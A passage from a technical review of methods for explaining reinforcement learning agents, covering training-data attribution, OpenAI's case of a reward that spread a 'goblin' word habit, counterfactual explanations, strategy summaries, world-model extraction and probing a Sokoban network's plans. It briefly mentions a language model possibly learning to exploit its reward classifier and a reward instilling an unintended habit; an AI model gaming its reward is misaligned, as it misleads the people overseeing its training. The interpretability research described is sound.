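Iᵢ is the influence of record *i*, rescaled so that rounds are comparable. The weight wᵢⱼ is higher when the network represents records *i* and *j* similarly. Roughness is low when similar records have similar influence. It stayed high in the first phase, dropped sharply in the second and remained low with small fluctuations in the third.

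The third phase makes a finished agent hard to explain. The final round's records are the easiest to have saved, but they have almost no influence on a habit that formed much earlier. To explain that habit, an engineer would need the batches and network weights from the middle of training, and would have to know which rounds to look at.

### Following an experience through later rounds

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning, since they don't estimate what would have happened without a given record. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts from that question and defines RL-LOO as the change in *f* after removing one use of a record from one update and replaying the rest of training, including the collection of new data.

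RL-IF approximates this without replaying anything. It tracks Δ, the shift in the network's weights that would result from the removal. At the update that used record *z*, the shift is the reverse of the step that *z* contributed:

Δ = (η/b) ∇ℓ(θ, z)

Here *b* is the number of records in the update. Every later update then changes the shift:

Δ(after) = A Δ(before) + B Δ(start of round)

The first term is the optimisation effect. A equals I − (η/b)H, where I is the identity matrix and H measures the curvature of the loss, that is, how its gradient changes as the weights change. With a single weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and an average curvature of 2, each update multiplies the shift by 0.8, so about 11 per cent of it remains after ten updates. With an average curvature of −2, the shift would grow about sixfold over the same ten updates.

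The second term is the sampling effect. B estimates how a slightly different policy would have collected different data, and how those data would have changed the update. It multiplies the shift at the start of the round because the policy collects its batch then. B is zero in the round where the removal happens because the policy has already collected that batch.

After the last update, the score is ∇f · Δ. Calculating Δ separately for each record would take far too long, so the algorithm runs backwards from the final weights and computes all the scores in one pass. It still needs the weights and the batch from every update it passes through.

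An experience's effect on the policy can change sign as training continues. In Lunar Lander, Liu and colleagues found that some records of actions that steadied the spacecraft looked harmful over one round but improved the policy several rounds later. They also found that single-round scores tend to overrate experiences from late in an episode.

### How well the scores match retraining

Liu and colleagues checked their estimates against the results of retraining. In larger tasks, the effect of a single record was too small to distinguish from chance, so they removed groups of 4,096 records. For each of 100 random groups, they added up its records' scores, retrained the agent 32 times without the group and measured the average change in a validation loss. They also tested single records in FrozenLake, a much smaller task.

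| Test | RL-IF | RL-IF without the sampling term | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, groups of records | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| HalfCheetah, groups of records | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| FrozenLake, single records | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The first two rows are rank correlations and the third is an ordinary correlation. In all three, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The TracIn result for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, was particularly uncertain, with a standard error of 0.10.

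The sampling term made no visible difference for the two simulated robots. Liu and colleagues prove that its relative effect grows slowly over many rounds if the learning rate is small enough and keeps shrinking. In FrozenLake, where the learning rate was higher and the loss less curved, including the term gave the best result. The simplified version scored lower than TracIn there, but the standard errors of about 0.16 are too large to rank the two.

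A correlation of 0.2 is weak evidence about any particular experience. If the scores and the true effects are roughly normally distributed, RL-IF will correctly identify the more influential of two randomly chosen groups of records about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 52 to 55 per cent for TracIn and 50 per cent for random guessing. Chance variation in the retrained agents also lowers the measured correlations, so the scores may be somewhat more accurate than these figures imply.

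The groups were also very large. In the paper's standard settings for these two robots, a whole round of training collects 4,096 records. The test also used validation loss, which reflects the agent's overall performance rather than a particular decision. If an engineer asks why Ant moved its left leg at one moment and RL-IF returns the ten most influential records, these correlations give little reason to trust the list. The FrozenLake result is more encouraging, but retraining takes so little compute there that an engineer could measure the effect directly.

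The method is also limited in how far back it can trace a decision. The group tests covered two consecutive rounds. The main filtering experiments used windows of at most five rounds, and in further tests on Ant and HalfCheetah, windows of up to ten brought no additional benefit. Training Ant took 500 rounds, so an experience from the first hundred that shaped the robot's final gait would be far outside the window.

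### Why weak scores can still improve training

Liu and colleagues used the simplified scores in a filtering method called RINSE. It trains normally for up to five rounds, scores all the records, then returns to the starting point and trains again without the worst records. Across six environments, it needed an average of 42.8 per cent fewer rollouts than standard PPO to reach the same performance. Scoring and repeating the training added 62 to 128 per cent to the computing time per round, so the whole process took slightly longer than standard training in Ant and FrozenLake.

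This success is compatible with a correlation of 0.2. A filter works if the records it discards are worse on average, and small advantages add up over thousands of records. An explanation of one decision doesn't benefit from this averaging, because the user reads only a few records.

The method also worked on GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model from 2021. The model learned to continue offensive prompts less offensively, using a classifier's score for each continuation as the reward. Liu and colleagues tested it on 200 toxic comments from a different dataset and scored the results with a separate classifier, in case the model had merely learned to exploit the first one. RINSE reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as IIF. At the same level of toxicity, its text was at least as fluent and varied.

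The comparison with IIF may be a little unfair, because Liu and colleagues set a low discard ratio of 10 per cent for both methods, while Hu and colleagues had removed about half the data on the same model and reported a fourfold reduction in total running time. Both sets of experiments show that attribution can speed up the training of a language model, but neither group tried to explain why the model wrote a particular sentence.

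### OpenAI's goblins

A developer can sometimes trace a habit to a reward signal instead of individual records. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent and of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

The first clue came from usage data. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. This personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins, roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

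OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from the model's reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI could make this comparison because it had kept the outputs and could examine this reward separately from the others, much as reward decomposition keeps reward sources separate.

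This didn't explain the goblins in ordinary conversations, where the Nerdy reward had never applied. OpenAI tracked mentions over training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. It concluded that the habit had spread from Nerdy conversations to ordinary ones. Reusing the model's own outputs as examples for later training could strengthen the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

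The evidence that the reward played a role is good, but the audit alone can't show whether it favoured goblins or playfulness in general. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and that may have raised their scores. An easy test would be to replace "goblin" with a duller word in the same answers and score them again, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words from the training data. Mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4 after the personality was withdrawn, but this shows only the effect of changing the instructions. The equivalent of a leave-one-out test would be to retrain the same model without the Nerdy reward, and OpenAI reports no such run. GPT-5.5 does not provide that test because its training began before anyone found the cause.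 It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions.

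## Explaining a finished agent by simulating its choices

An engineer who takes over another team's robot may have only the finished policy and none of its training data. The engineer can still run the policy in a simulator, or in a model of the environment learned from new experience, then make it take a different action and compare the results.

### Comparing the agent's plan with the user's

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, build explanations from such comparisons. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The method simulates both plans, translates the states into outcomes that people recognise and reports the difference.

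The simplest way to simulate the user's plan would be to force every action in it. van der Waa and colleagues instead add a bonus to the learned Q-values, so that the agent leans towards the plan but can still depart from it:

Q_alternative(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_user(s, a)

Q_user gives higher values to the actions in the user's question. This effect weakens with distance from the state the user asked about, so the agent gradually returns to its own policy.

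At the fork, the robot takes the short route only if that route's value gets a bonus of more than 1.04. A bonus of 1.15 raises the value from 4.86 to 6.01, just above the long route's 5.90, and the robot then continues under its own policy. The published formula would not produce this bonus because it multiplies the difference between the two actions' immediate rewards, which are both zero at the fork. Using the difference in Q-values instead would solve the problem.

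Van der Waa and colleagues propose naming the outcomes by training classifiers to recognise events such as "at the goal" or "next to the monster". Designers label each outcome as good or bad. The explanation then lists the outcomes that only the agent's policy leads to. A fuller version also lists those that only the other policy leads to.

Over many runs, the long route leads only to the goal, while the short route leads to the goal or the stairs. The first kind of list is therefore empty, because the long route has no outcome that the short route lacks, but the fuller version includes the stairs.

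For environments with random transitions, van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable transition at each step or building a Markov chain of the possible paths. The first option fails at the fork because the most probable path on either route reaches the goal and never includes the stairs.

### Measuring the risk on the short route

Repeated simulation avoids this problem. If an engineer sends the robot down the short route 1,000 times, about 200 runs will end on the stairs. The engineer can report that the short route reaches the goal on the third step in 80 per cent of runs and ends in a fall in 20 per cent, while the long route always reaches the goal on the sixth step. These simulations recover the reward sources, states, timing and odds without any record of training.

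Fourteen runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall, but estimating the rate of falls to within about 2.5 percentage points takes roughly 1,000 runs. If an accident happens once in a thousand runs, it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

How often each outcome occurs also matters. If the robot had a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling down the stairs on the long route, that fall would be a possible outcome of both routes, and a method that reports only unshared outcomes would omit it.

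The consequences still don't fully explain the choice. A robot trained with γ = 0.8 faces the same odds but takes the short route, so an engineer also needs to know the rewards and the discount factor to understand why this robot takes the long one.

van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which one helped them more. Participants tended to prefer explanations that covered the whole policy and gave ample information. The study measured preferences, not understanding, and the researchers note that explanations of single actions may have seemed trivial in such a simple grid.

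*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared complete explanations of a policy with contrastive ones, which refer to another policy the user already knows. The complete explanations were generally more effective when they were the same size as the contrastive ones or smaller, and no worse when they were larger.

### Action influence models

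A simulated trajectory shows the order of events, but users have to work out for themselves which events caused which. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) represents the causes explicitly in an action influence model, a graph whose arrows connect variables and are each labelled with the action that makes the influence possible. In a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables, more supply depots allow the agent to train more units, which can destroy more enemy units and buildings.

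A person has to draw the arrows in the causal graph by hand. Regression models then learn the size of each effect from transitions saved during training, though engineers could also collect new ones in a simulator. The method reports only the first and last links of a causal chain to keep explanations short.

Suppose a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks. The method compares the causal chains of the two actions. In the published example, the agent had one depot and the best number according to the model was three, so the explanation was that the agent needed more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

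Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people, divided evenly among four groups. After watching clips with or without explanations, participants predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They earned two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
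| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the group without explanations did barely better. The causal group scored significantly higher than the groups given relevant variables (p = 0.034) or no explanation (p = 0.006). The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

The graph describes how the game works, which may not be how the agent makes decisions. A designer drawing a graph for CoinRun would probably put the coin at the end of every chain, because it is the only source of reward. The explanations would then describe the agent as jumping over obstacles to reach the coin, even for agents that run straight past it.

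Madumal and colleagues tested the learned equations by using them to predict agents' actions in six environments. With linear regression, accuracy ranged from 57 per cent for a simulated walking robot to 95 per cent for StarCraft II. In CoinRun, even perfect accuracy on the training levels would not reveal the mistake, because both goals lead to the same moves in those levels.

### COViz and reward decomposition

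*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that shows users the outcome of an alternative action instead of describing it in text. At each state in a simulated run, COViz makes the agent take its second-best action and then lets the policy continue. In the paper's driving game, a video shows the next seven steps, with a red rectangle marking where the car would have gone. Explanations built from influence predictors use a similar pair of simulations but also identify the sources of reward.

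COViz selects moments to show by comparing the values of the states where the two paths end:

importance = | V(end of chosen path) − V(end of alternative path) |

This suits a driving game with no final destination. But at the fork, both routes finish within seven steps and every final state has a value of zero, so the importance is zero. Stopping after two steps would give a more sensible 7.29 − 6 = 1.29.

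Amitai and colleagues trained three driving agents with different rewards for speed, changing lanes and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants judged which of two rewards influenced each agent more. In the first study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation, and in the second, 49 people saw three types.

| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent only | 31% | not tested |
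| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward decomposition | 64% | 63% |

COViz and reward decomposition did not differ significantly in either study (p = 0.22 and p = 0.064), but the combination outperformed both. Amitai and colleagues describe each method alone as better than guessing. That can be true only if participants had more than two possible answers, because guessing between two would be right 50 per cent of the time.

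Participants' preferences were a poor guide to accuracy. In the second study, 57 per cent ranked COViz first and 53 per cent ranked the combination of COViz and reward decomposition last. The combination also cannot be used with most finished agents, because reward decomposition requires separate Q-values for each source of reward.

Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that COViz does not explicitly explain why an agent acts as it does, and that an agent can often undo a single forced action. When they selected moments by the gaps between Q-values, the agents returned to their original paths so quickly that the two trajectories looked almost identical.

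### What would have to be different

A user may also want to know what would have made the agent act as expected. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, address this question for agents trained with DreamerV3. This algorithm learns a world model, which predicts the next state, and uses it to train the policy. Singh and colleagues add a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state:

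forward model: P(s′ | s, a)

reverse model: P(s | s′, a)

The forward model predicts the state that the user's preferred action would lead to. The reverse model uses that state and the action to generate an image of a state that could have come before. Singh and colleagues present this image as the world in which the agent would have chosen the user's action.

The reverse model trains alongside the agent on the same replay data, but in reverse order and without the rewards. It is therefore a record made during training, although engineers could train one later if they still had the data.

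Singh and colleagues tested the images in a modified version of Crafter, where agents collected ingredients and made coffee. They trained each agent on one fixed layout, then changed the layout so that the agent failed or took longer. All 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots of the agent, and 37 also saw the generated images. Participants had to choose the change from 16 combinations of an object and an event.

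| Change to the environment | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All changes | 65% | 27% |

People who saw the images also reported more trust and less mental effort, and took about as long to answer.

The task favoured the images because the agents had seen only one layout. The images therefore mostly showed the environment before the change, and participants could find the answer by comparing two pictures. A screenshot of the original layout might have worked as well.

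Singh and colleagues also don't report testing whether an agent placed in the generated state takes the user's action. A reverse model learns which states came before others, which doesn't always show what would change the agent's decision. Given the first cell of the short route, it would return an image of the fork, since the robot entered the short route from there while exploring. But the trained robot chooses the long route at the fork.

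A robot trained in a building where fewer than about 13.5 per cent of short runs ended in a fall would choose the short route. Making the stairs safer now would not change the finished robot's choice unless it altered what the robot observes at the fork.

### Selecting moments to watch

These methods mostly answer questions about a particular decision, but users may not know which decisions to ask about. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, argue that summaries save effort by showing a range of situations without requiring many queries. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, which Amir and Amir (2018) introduced in *HIGHLIGHTS*, looks for states where the best and worst actions differ most in value:

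I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The original study used three Pacman agents with different amounts of training. According to Sequeira and Gervasio, these summaries helped people judge the agents' relative performance better than the other summaries tested.

The formula is less useful at the fork, where the importance is 5.90 − 4.86 = 1.04. Importance then rises in every cell of the long route, reaching 10 − 8.1 = 1.90 just before the goal, because discounted values are higher there and stepping back loses more value. A one-clip summary would therefore centre on the robot's last step and could leave out the fork, the only junction on its path.

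Sequeira and Gervasio select moments in several ways, which they call interestingness elements. These include common and rare states, states with a higher or lower value than all those that can follow, and likely sequences from a low-value state to a high-value one. They also look for states where the agent's choices were consistent or varied, using the evenness of its past actions:

evenness = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N

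Here p(a) is the share of visits on which the agent took action *a*, and N is the number of actions. Evenness is 0 if the agent always took the same action and 1 if it took every action equally often. In the Frogger experiment, the counts came from both training and test games, but the clips came only from test games.

One study analysed answers from 77 people who watched summaries of three agents. No single type of summary gave an accurate impression of every agent. Showing only good or only bad moments could mislead people, while a mixture of common and rare states worked fairly well. People who saw one clip of every type were the least confident and generally made poor judgments.

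The summaries worked badly for the agent with the large penalty for drowning. Participants thought it needed practice everywhere, although its main difficulty was jumping onto the logs. The scoring made this result look worse, because it measured the need for practice by deaths in each area. This agent never died in the river, so participants who correctly chose the river scored worse.

In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) rank whole trajectories instead of single moments. They multiply the HIGHLIGHTS importance of each state by a measure of progress towards the goal, then average the products over the trajectory. Their preferred measure of progress is the state's value divided by the value of the final state. They then force a different action at each step of the top trajectory and simulate what follows.

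In Lunar Lander, the five trajectories ranked highest by the new score had an average reward of 207, compared with 117 for the top five under the original importance formula. Every alternative to the new score's top trajectory earned a lower reward, whereas some alternatives to the original formula's choice earned more. But sorting the trajectories by reward would also find successful landings, so this result does not show that the new score identifies why they succeeded. Clifford F and colleagues did not test the explanations on users, and they acknowledge that the ranking is less informative for fully trained agents, whose trajectories are nearly all equally good.

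When outcomes depend partly on chance, each alternative would also need many simulations, because a single forced run along the short route would usually look better than the route the robot chose.

### Simulated and expected futures

Even a perfect summary of simulated behaviour shows only what will happen, which can differ from what the agent learned to expect if the simulator does not match the training environment. For example, if someone builds the simulator from a floor plan that omits the stairs, the short route always reaches the goal and the robot's detour looks like a mistake.

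Skewed training data can have the opposite effect. The robot that had ten lucky short runs seems to accept a risk that its Q-values don't include. The poorly trained blackjack agent has the same kind of gap, and errors in the learning algorithm can cause one even when the data are good.

If the agent has Q-values, an engineer can look for such a gap by comparing them with average simulated returns. The lucky robot's Q-value for the short route is 8.1, but its simulated returns average 4.86, a difference that 50 runs would usually reveal. A well-trained robot tested in the simulator without stairs would have a Q-value of 4.86 but an average simulated return of 8.1. The comparison doesn't show whether the simulator, the data or the algorithm caused the mismatch. If nobody kept a PPO agent's value network, there is no estimate to compare.

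A world model trained on the agent's own data may come closer to what the agent expects. For the lucky robot, such a model would predict no falls, just as the Q-values imply. Singh and colleagues make a similar argument for models trained alongside the policy, but note that the models' predictions depend on how well training covered the relevant states. The model is most likely to be wrong about alternatives the agent rarely tried.

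Inferring intentions from behaviour runs into the same gap. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure how close a policy comes to maximising the probability of an event:

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

P_min and P_max are the event's lowest and highest probabilities under the policies being compared. If the event is falling down the stairs, these are 0 and 0.2, because even a robot that tried to fall would do so on only one in five trips by the short route. A robot that takes the short route to reach the goal also has a 0.2 chance of falling, so its quotient is 1, the strongest possible evidence that it intended to fall.

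Cano Córdoba and colleagues guard against this by drawing no conclusion when P_max − P_min, which they call the scope of agency, is too small. A scope of 0.2 might fall below their threshold, but on the polished floor, where half of all short runs end in a fall, the scope would be 0.5 and the quotient would still be 1. They acknowledge that agents may act on inaccurate models, and they treat the result as evidence of intention, not proof.

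### When the consequences are enough

van der Waa and colleagues believe that people without expertise in reinforcement learning mostly want to know the consequences of an agent's behaviour and whether the agent rates them as good or bad. This is a reasonable reply for many users. A building manager deciding whether to switch on the lucky robot needs to know that it will fall on one run in five. The robot's own estimate of zero would be dangerously misleading.

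An engineer who has to repair the robot needs more. Suppose a second robot has accurate estimates but takes the short route because its discount factor is 0.8. Without retraining, both robots take the same path and fall equally often. Retraining with a stairs penalty above 14.4 would make the second robot choose the long route, but retraining the first on its old data with a higher penalty would change nothing, because those data contain no falls to penalise.

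## Extracting what the policy and its network still hold

A table of best actions for a single task holds little else. But some agents can follow many instructions, and their choices reveal more. Most agents also compute their choices with a deep network, whose internal activity can contain information that never appears in the output.

### World models inside policies

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, in the sense of estimates of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can extract these estimates without seeing its Q-values or network.

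The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. Its policy takes both a state and a goal. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals ("reach the kitchen, then return to the charging point") or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

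The robot at the fork needs two changes to qualify. It must accept instructions, and it must be able to climb back up after a fall, because a run that ends at the foot of the stairs would break the rule that every state is reachable. An observer can then give it this instruction, with some number in place of *k*:

"Either press the green button, then take the last step of the short route ten times and fall at most *k* times, or press the red button, then take that step ten times and fall more than *k* times."

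The buttons make the robot's choice visible in its first action, so it never has to attempt the step. With a one-in-five risk of falling, the chance of at most *k* falls in ten attempts is 0.38 when *k* is 1 and 0.68 when *k* is 2. A perfectly competent robot therefore presses red when *k* is 0 or 1 and green when *k* is 2. The observer estimates the risk by subtracting a half from the value of *k* at which the choice switches and dividing by the number of attempts, which gives (2 − 0.5)/10 = 0.15. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at 20 and the estimate is 0.195. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole model.

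Richens and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimate P̂ is limited by

| P̂ − P | ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An instruction with 100 attempts has a depth of 201. At that depth, the estimate of a true risk of 0.2 is within 0.04 if the robot achieves the best possible success rate, and within 0.057 if it achieves only half that rate. An agent that can follow long instructions, even unreliably, must therefore have accurate information about its environment. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If the robot fell once in a thousand attempts, an estimate of zero would satisfy the bound.

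The result fails for short-sighted agents, which only have to achieve goals on the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues point out that if every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were. The agent's choices therefore can't rule out any probability between 0 and 1 for any transition.

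*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that sometimes act at random. For a randomising agent that sees the full state, the observer checks which button it presses more than half the time. The guarantee is looser and requires a failure rate below one half. With 100 attempts, a risk of 0.2 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the maximum error rises from 0.042 to 0.066. Cifuentes also shows that simpler instructions are enough, using goals with only two alternative sequences, whereas the ten-attempt instruction above covers 1,024 possible orders of falls and safe steps.

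### Testing the extraction

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in randomly generated environments with 20 states, five actions, and at most five possible outcomes per action. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents with goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for the most experienced with goals of depth 200 or more. The extraction worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence.

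Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents rather than the procedure. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times. If the five outcomes were equally likely, estimating their probabilities from 100 observations would by itself give an average error of about 0.032, almost exactly the procedure's error.

However, each of these agents learned an explicit model from its random steps and planned with it, although the extraction procedure used only the agent's choices. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model that is known to be there. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model, for example with PPO, would be competent enough for the theorem to apply.

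### Known goals and unknown rewards

The theorem is consistent with the finding that a policy does not determine the rewards it was trained on. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward, given a policy and a known environment, while Richens and colleagues look for the environment, given a policy and known goals. The observer at the fork supplies the goals, so the answers carry no information about what earned reward in training. The extracted model would include a one-in-five risk of falling but would not show whether anyone had penalised the falls.

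This method can expose a false belief. Imagine an instruction-following version of the lucky robot, whose ten recorded runs along the short route all reached the goal. It would press green for every value of *k*, even when green means no falls at all, and the observer would estimate the risk as zero. In the real building, pressing green for *k* = 0 succeeds 11 per cent of the time and pressing red 89 per cent, so this robot is far from competent and the original theorem guarantees little about it. But Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is competent when judged by its own model, the same procedure returns that model. P-learning can also recover false beliefs, but it requires the agent's Q-values, whereas this method requires only the agent's choices.

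Few agents would understand an instruction to fall more than twice in ten attempts, which limits the method in practice. The proof also shows only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses such a model to plan, and investigating whether it does requires access to the network.

### Probing a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and a good player has to think ahead. Several groups have studied a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which learns the game by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning it isn't given a model of the game or trained to build one. The version they studied has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer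 stores a set of numbers for every square of the board and carries them over from one move to the next.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in these numbers with linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on a network's internal activity to predict a chosen fact. For each possible answer *k*, a linear probe calculates a score

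score(k) = w_k · g

where *g* is the list of numbers the network stores for a square and w_k is a list of learned weights. The answer with the highest score is the prediction.

Bush and colleagues chose two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never. They let the trained agent play 3,000 episodes, labelled every square with what later happened there, and trained the probes on those labels.

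A powerful enough classifier might work out the agent's next moves from the board by itself, and its success would then not be evidence about what the network represents. To guard against this, Bush and colleagues kept their smallest probes to just 160 weights and gave them only the 32 numbers for a single square in one layer. They also trained comparison probes on the raw picture of the board, and these did far worse. Across the whole board, the predictions from the network's activations usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, although some had gaps.

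Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained similar probes on harder levels. Their box probe predicted pushes up to 50 moves ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy.

The plans also improve while the network computes. Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, and the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate during those steps. They also examined the network every million transitions for the first 50 million transitions of training. It began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

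This helps to explain why the agent often walks in circles at the start of a level, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan changed 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times, and they argue that the agent paces to gain time for computation before an irreversible push. Someone who looked only at the agent's behaviour or rewards would have seen just wasted moves.

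### From prediction to use

A probe can succeed even if the agent doesn't use the information. Suppose the lucky robot's policy is a network, and an engineer trains a probe on simulated runs to predict falls. The network has to encode which cell the robot is in, so the probe can learn that one run in five from the last short cell ends on the stairs. The probe's predictions will be correct, but it learned the one-in-five risk from the simulator's labels, since the robot's training data contained no falls.

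Researchers can test for use by changing the network's activity and observing whether the behaviour changes to match. Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change that raised a probe's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + w × max(0, α − w · h) / ‖w‖²

Here *h* is the original activity, *w* the probe's weights and ‖w‖² the sum of their squares. For example, to make the network represent "this box will go up", they raised the score for "up" and set the scores for the other answers to zero. They then counted how often the agent acted accordingly.

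| Probe | Accuracy of prediction (F1, out of 100) | Average effect on behaviour | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The F1 score combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction but had less effect on behaviour, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the network uses the information. The last column counts an intervention as successful if any of the alternative directions worked without pushing a box into an obvious dead end, so the network isn't penalised for resisting a bad direction.

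Bush and colleagues ran a test much like the fork. They built levels with a short route and a long route, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. This made the agent take the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the layer. In similar levels where a box had two routes, the intervention worked 56 to 81 per cent of the time.

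Changes of a similar size in random directions also worked in about 30 per cent of attempts for the agent's route and 4 to 32 per cent for the box's. Some of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the network rather than rewriting its plan, but in most layers the targeted changes worked much more often than the random ones.

The two groups appear to disagree about the agent's own direction, but they tested it differently. Bush and colleagues, who report success rates above 90 per cent, used purpose-built levels with no boxes to push along the way and altered many squares at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues, who report an average effect of 7 per cent, used hard levels and altered only the agent's current square, while the rest of the network still held the old plan. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignores the information, because the researchers may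 have changed too little of it or changed it when it didn't matter.

### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found support for this explanation. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they read the plan without training any probes. The network has 96 channels, each storing one number per square. Many correspond to a single direction. If a "down" channel is active at a square, a box that reaches that square will go down. They inspected every channel by hand and classified 59 as path channels, which hold the future routes of the boxes and the agent. The other 37 hold the next action or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

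To check this classification, they erased what a group of channels remembered from the previous step, while letting the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Because the path group is larger, they also erased a random 37 of its channels, and the share still fell by 41.3 per cent.

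Directly changing the box channels altered the agent's action as intended 86.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the best-case figure for the earlier probe. For the agent's own movement, the figure rose from 20.7 to 53.2 per cent. The researchers attribute the remaining failures to moments when the agent is pushing a box, because the agent channels don't influence its action then.

The weights that connect these channels contain part of a transition model. If a box is due to move right from one square, the weights activate the "right" channel at the next square, which extends the path. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase its last steps so that another route can form. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 allowed the agent, which had trained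 only on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 level. The same structures appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

It is less clear whether this counts as search. Bush and colleagues interpret the revised paths as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. The 2024 study looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none, and it concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't compare several complete plans and pick the best. For someone who wants an explanation, a path shows where a box will go but not what the alternatives were worth.

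The decoded plans recover one kind of lost content, the states that the agent expects to pass through, without any record from training. Sokoban has no randomness, so running the policy would also reveal the final route, but the decoded plans also show routes that the agent considered and dropped. In one level, the plan was first to push a box down and then right, but it later changed to a different path.

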